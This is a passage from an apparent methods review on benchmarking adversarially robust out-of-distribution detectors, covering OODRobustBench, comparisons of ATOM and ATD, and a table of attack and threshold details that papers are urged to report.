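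The benchmark *OODRobustBench* (Li, 2024) measures how well a classifier resists attacks when its inputs or the type of attack differ from those in training. Despite its name, it does not test whether a detector rejects new classes. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, it covers 23 data shifts and six unforeseen attack types, and its code builds on RobustBench.

Li found a strong linear relationship between a classifier's robustness on familiar data and its robustness on shifted data. If the same were true of detectors, results on one attacked set would predict results on others well, but ATOM's reversals between corrupted and norm-bounded inputs suggest that it may not be. As of October 2026, no established benchmark appears to standardise attacked OOD inputs as RobustBench does for classifiers.

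### What a paper should report

Without a difficulty score, a paper has to describe its attacked set well enough for others to rebuild it. Gursoy and Mansard nearly do this for their ten classifier attacks, listing the objective, norm and implementation of each in a table. The table gives enough detail to repeat the masked PGD attack, which uses 40 steps of size 0.01 and a patch 60 pixels wide. But for ordinary PGD, it refers only to the software's defaults. Different settings may explain why their PGD results are so far from those of Lorenz and colleagues.

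| What to report | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Source, number and resizing of the base images, with separate results for each set | An average can hide opposite results on different sets |
| Whether the attack targets the detector or the classifier, and whether it alters ID inputs, OOD inputs or both | ATOM can appear more robust than ATD |
| Norm, budget, pixel range and the resolution at which the attacker makes the change | The same number can stand for changes of different sizes |
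| Objective, number and size of steps, restarts, starting points and software version | A weak search can look like a robust detector |
| The model that the attack used, and whether the set is fixed or regenerated | Readers can't tell a lower limit from an attempt at the worst case |
| The inputs that set the threshold, and which version of FPR95 applies | The same scores can give two different rates |

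For attacks without a norm budget, the third row should instead give the full list of corruptions or the limits on rotation, colour and other variations. A paper that uses a generator should also explain how someone checked that the altered pictures were still OOD.

Results at several perturbation budgets are more informative than a result at one, because they show how the false positive rate grows with the budget and produce sets that can be ordered by inclusion. The result on natural inputs belongs with them as the zero-budget case.

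It also helps to run the same attack on a well-known undefended detector, such as the softmax score. If the attack barely affects that detector, it is probably weak, and a good result for the new detector is little evidence that it is robust. A strong effect on the softmax score is less conclusive, since the attack may still fail against a detector whose output is flat.

The paper should include the original images, the attacked images and the attack code. Other researchers could then test on the same fixed set of attacked images, or use the original images and code to generate a new set for a different detector.
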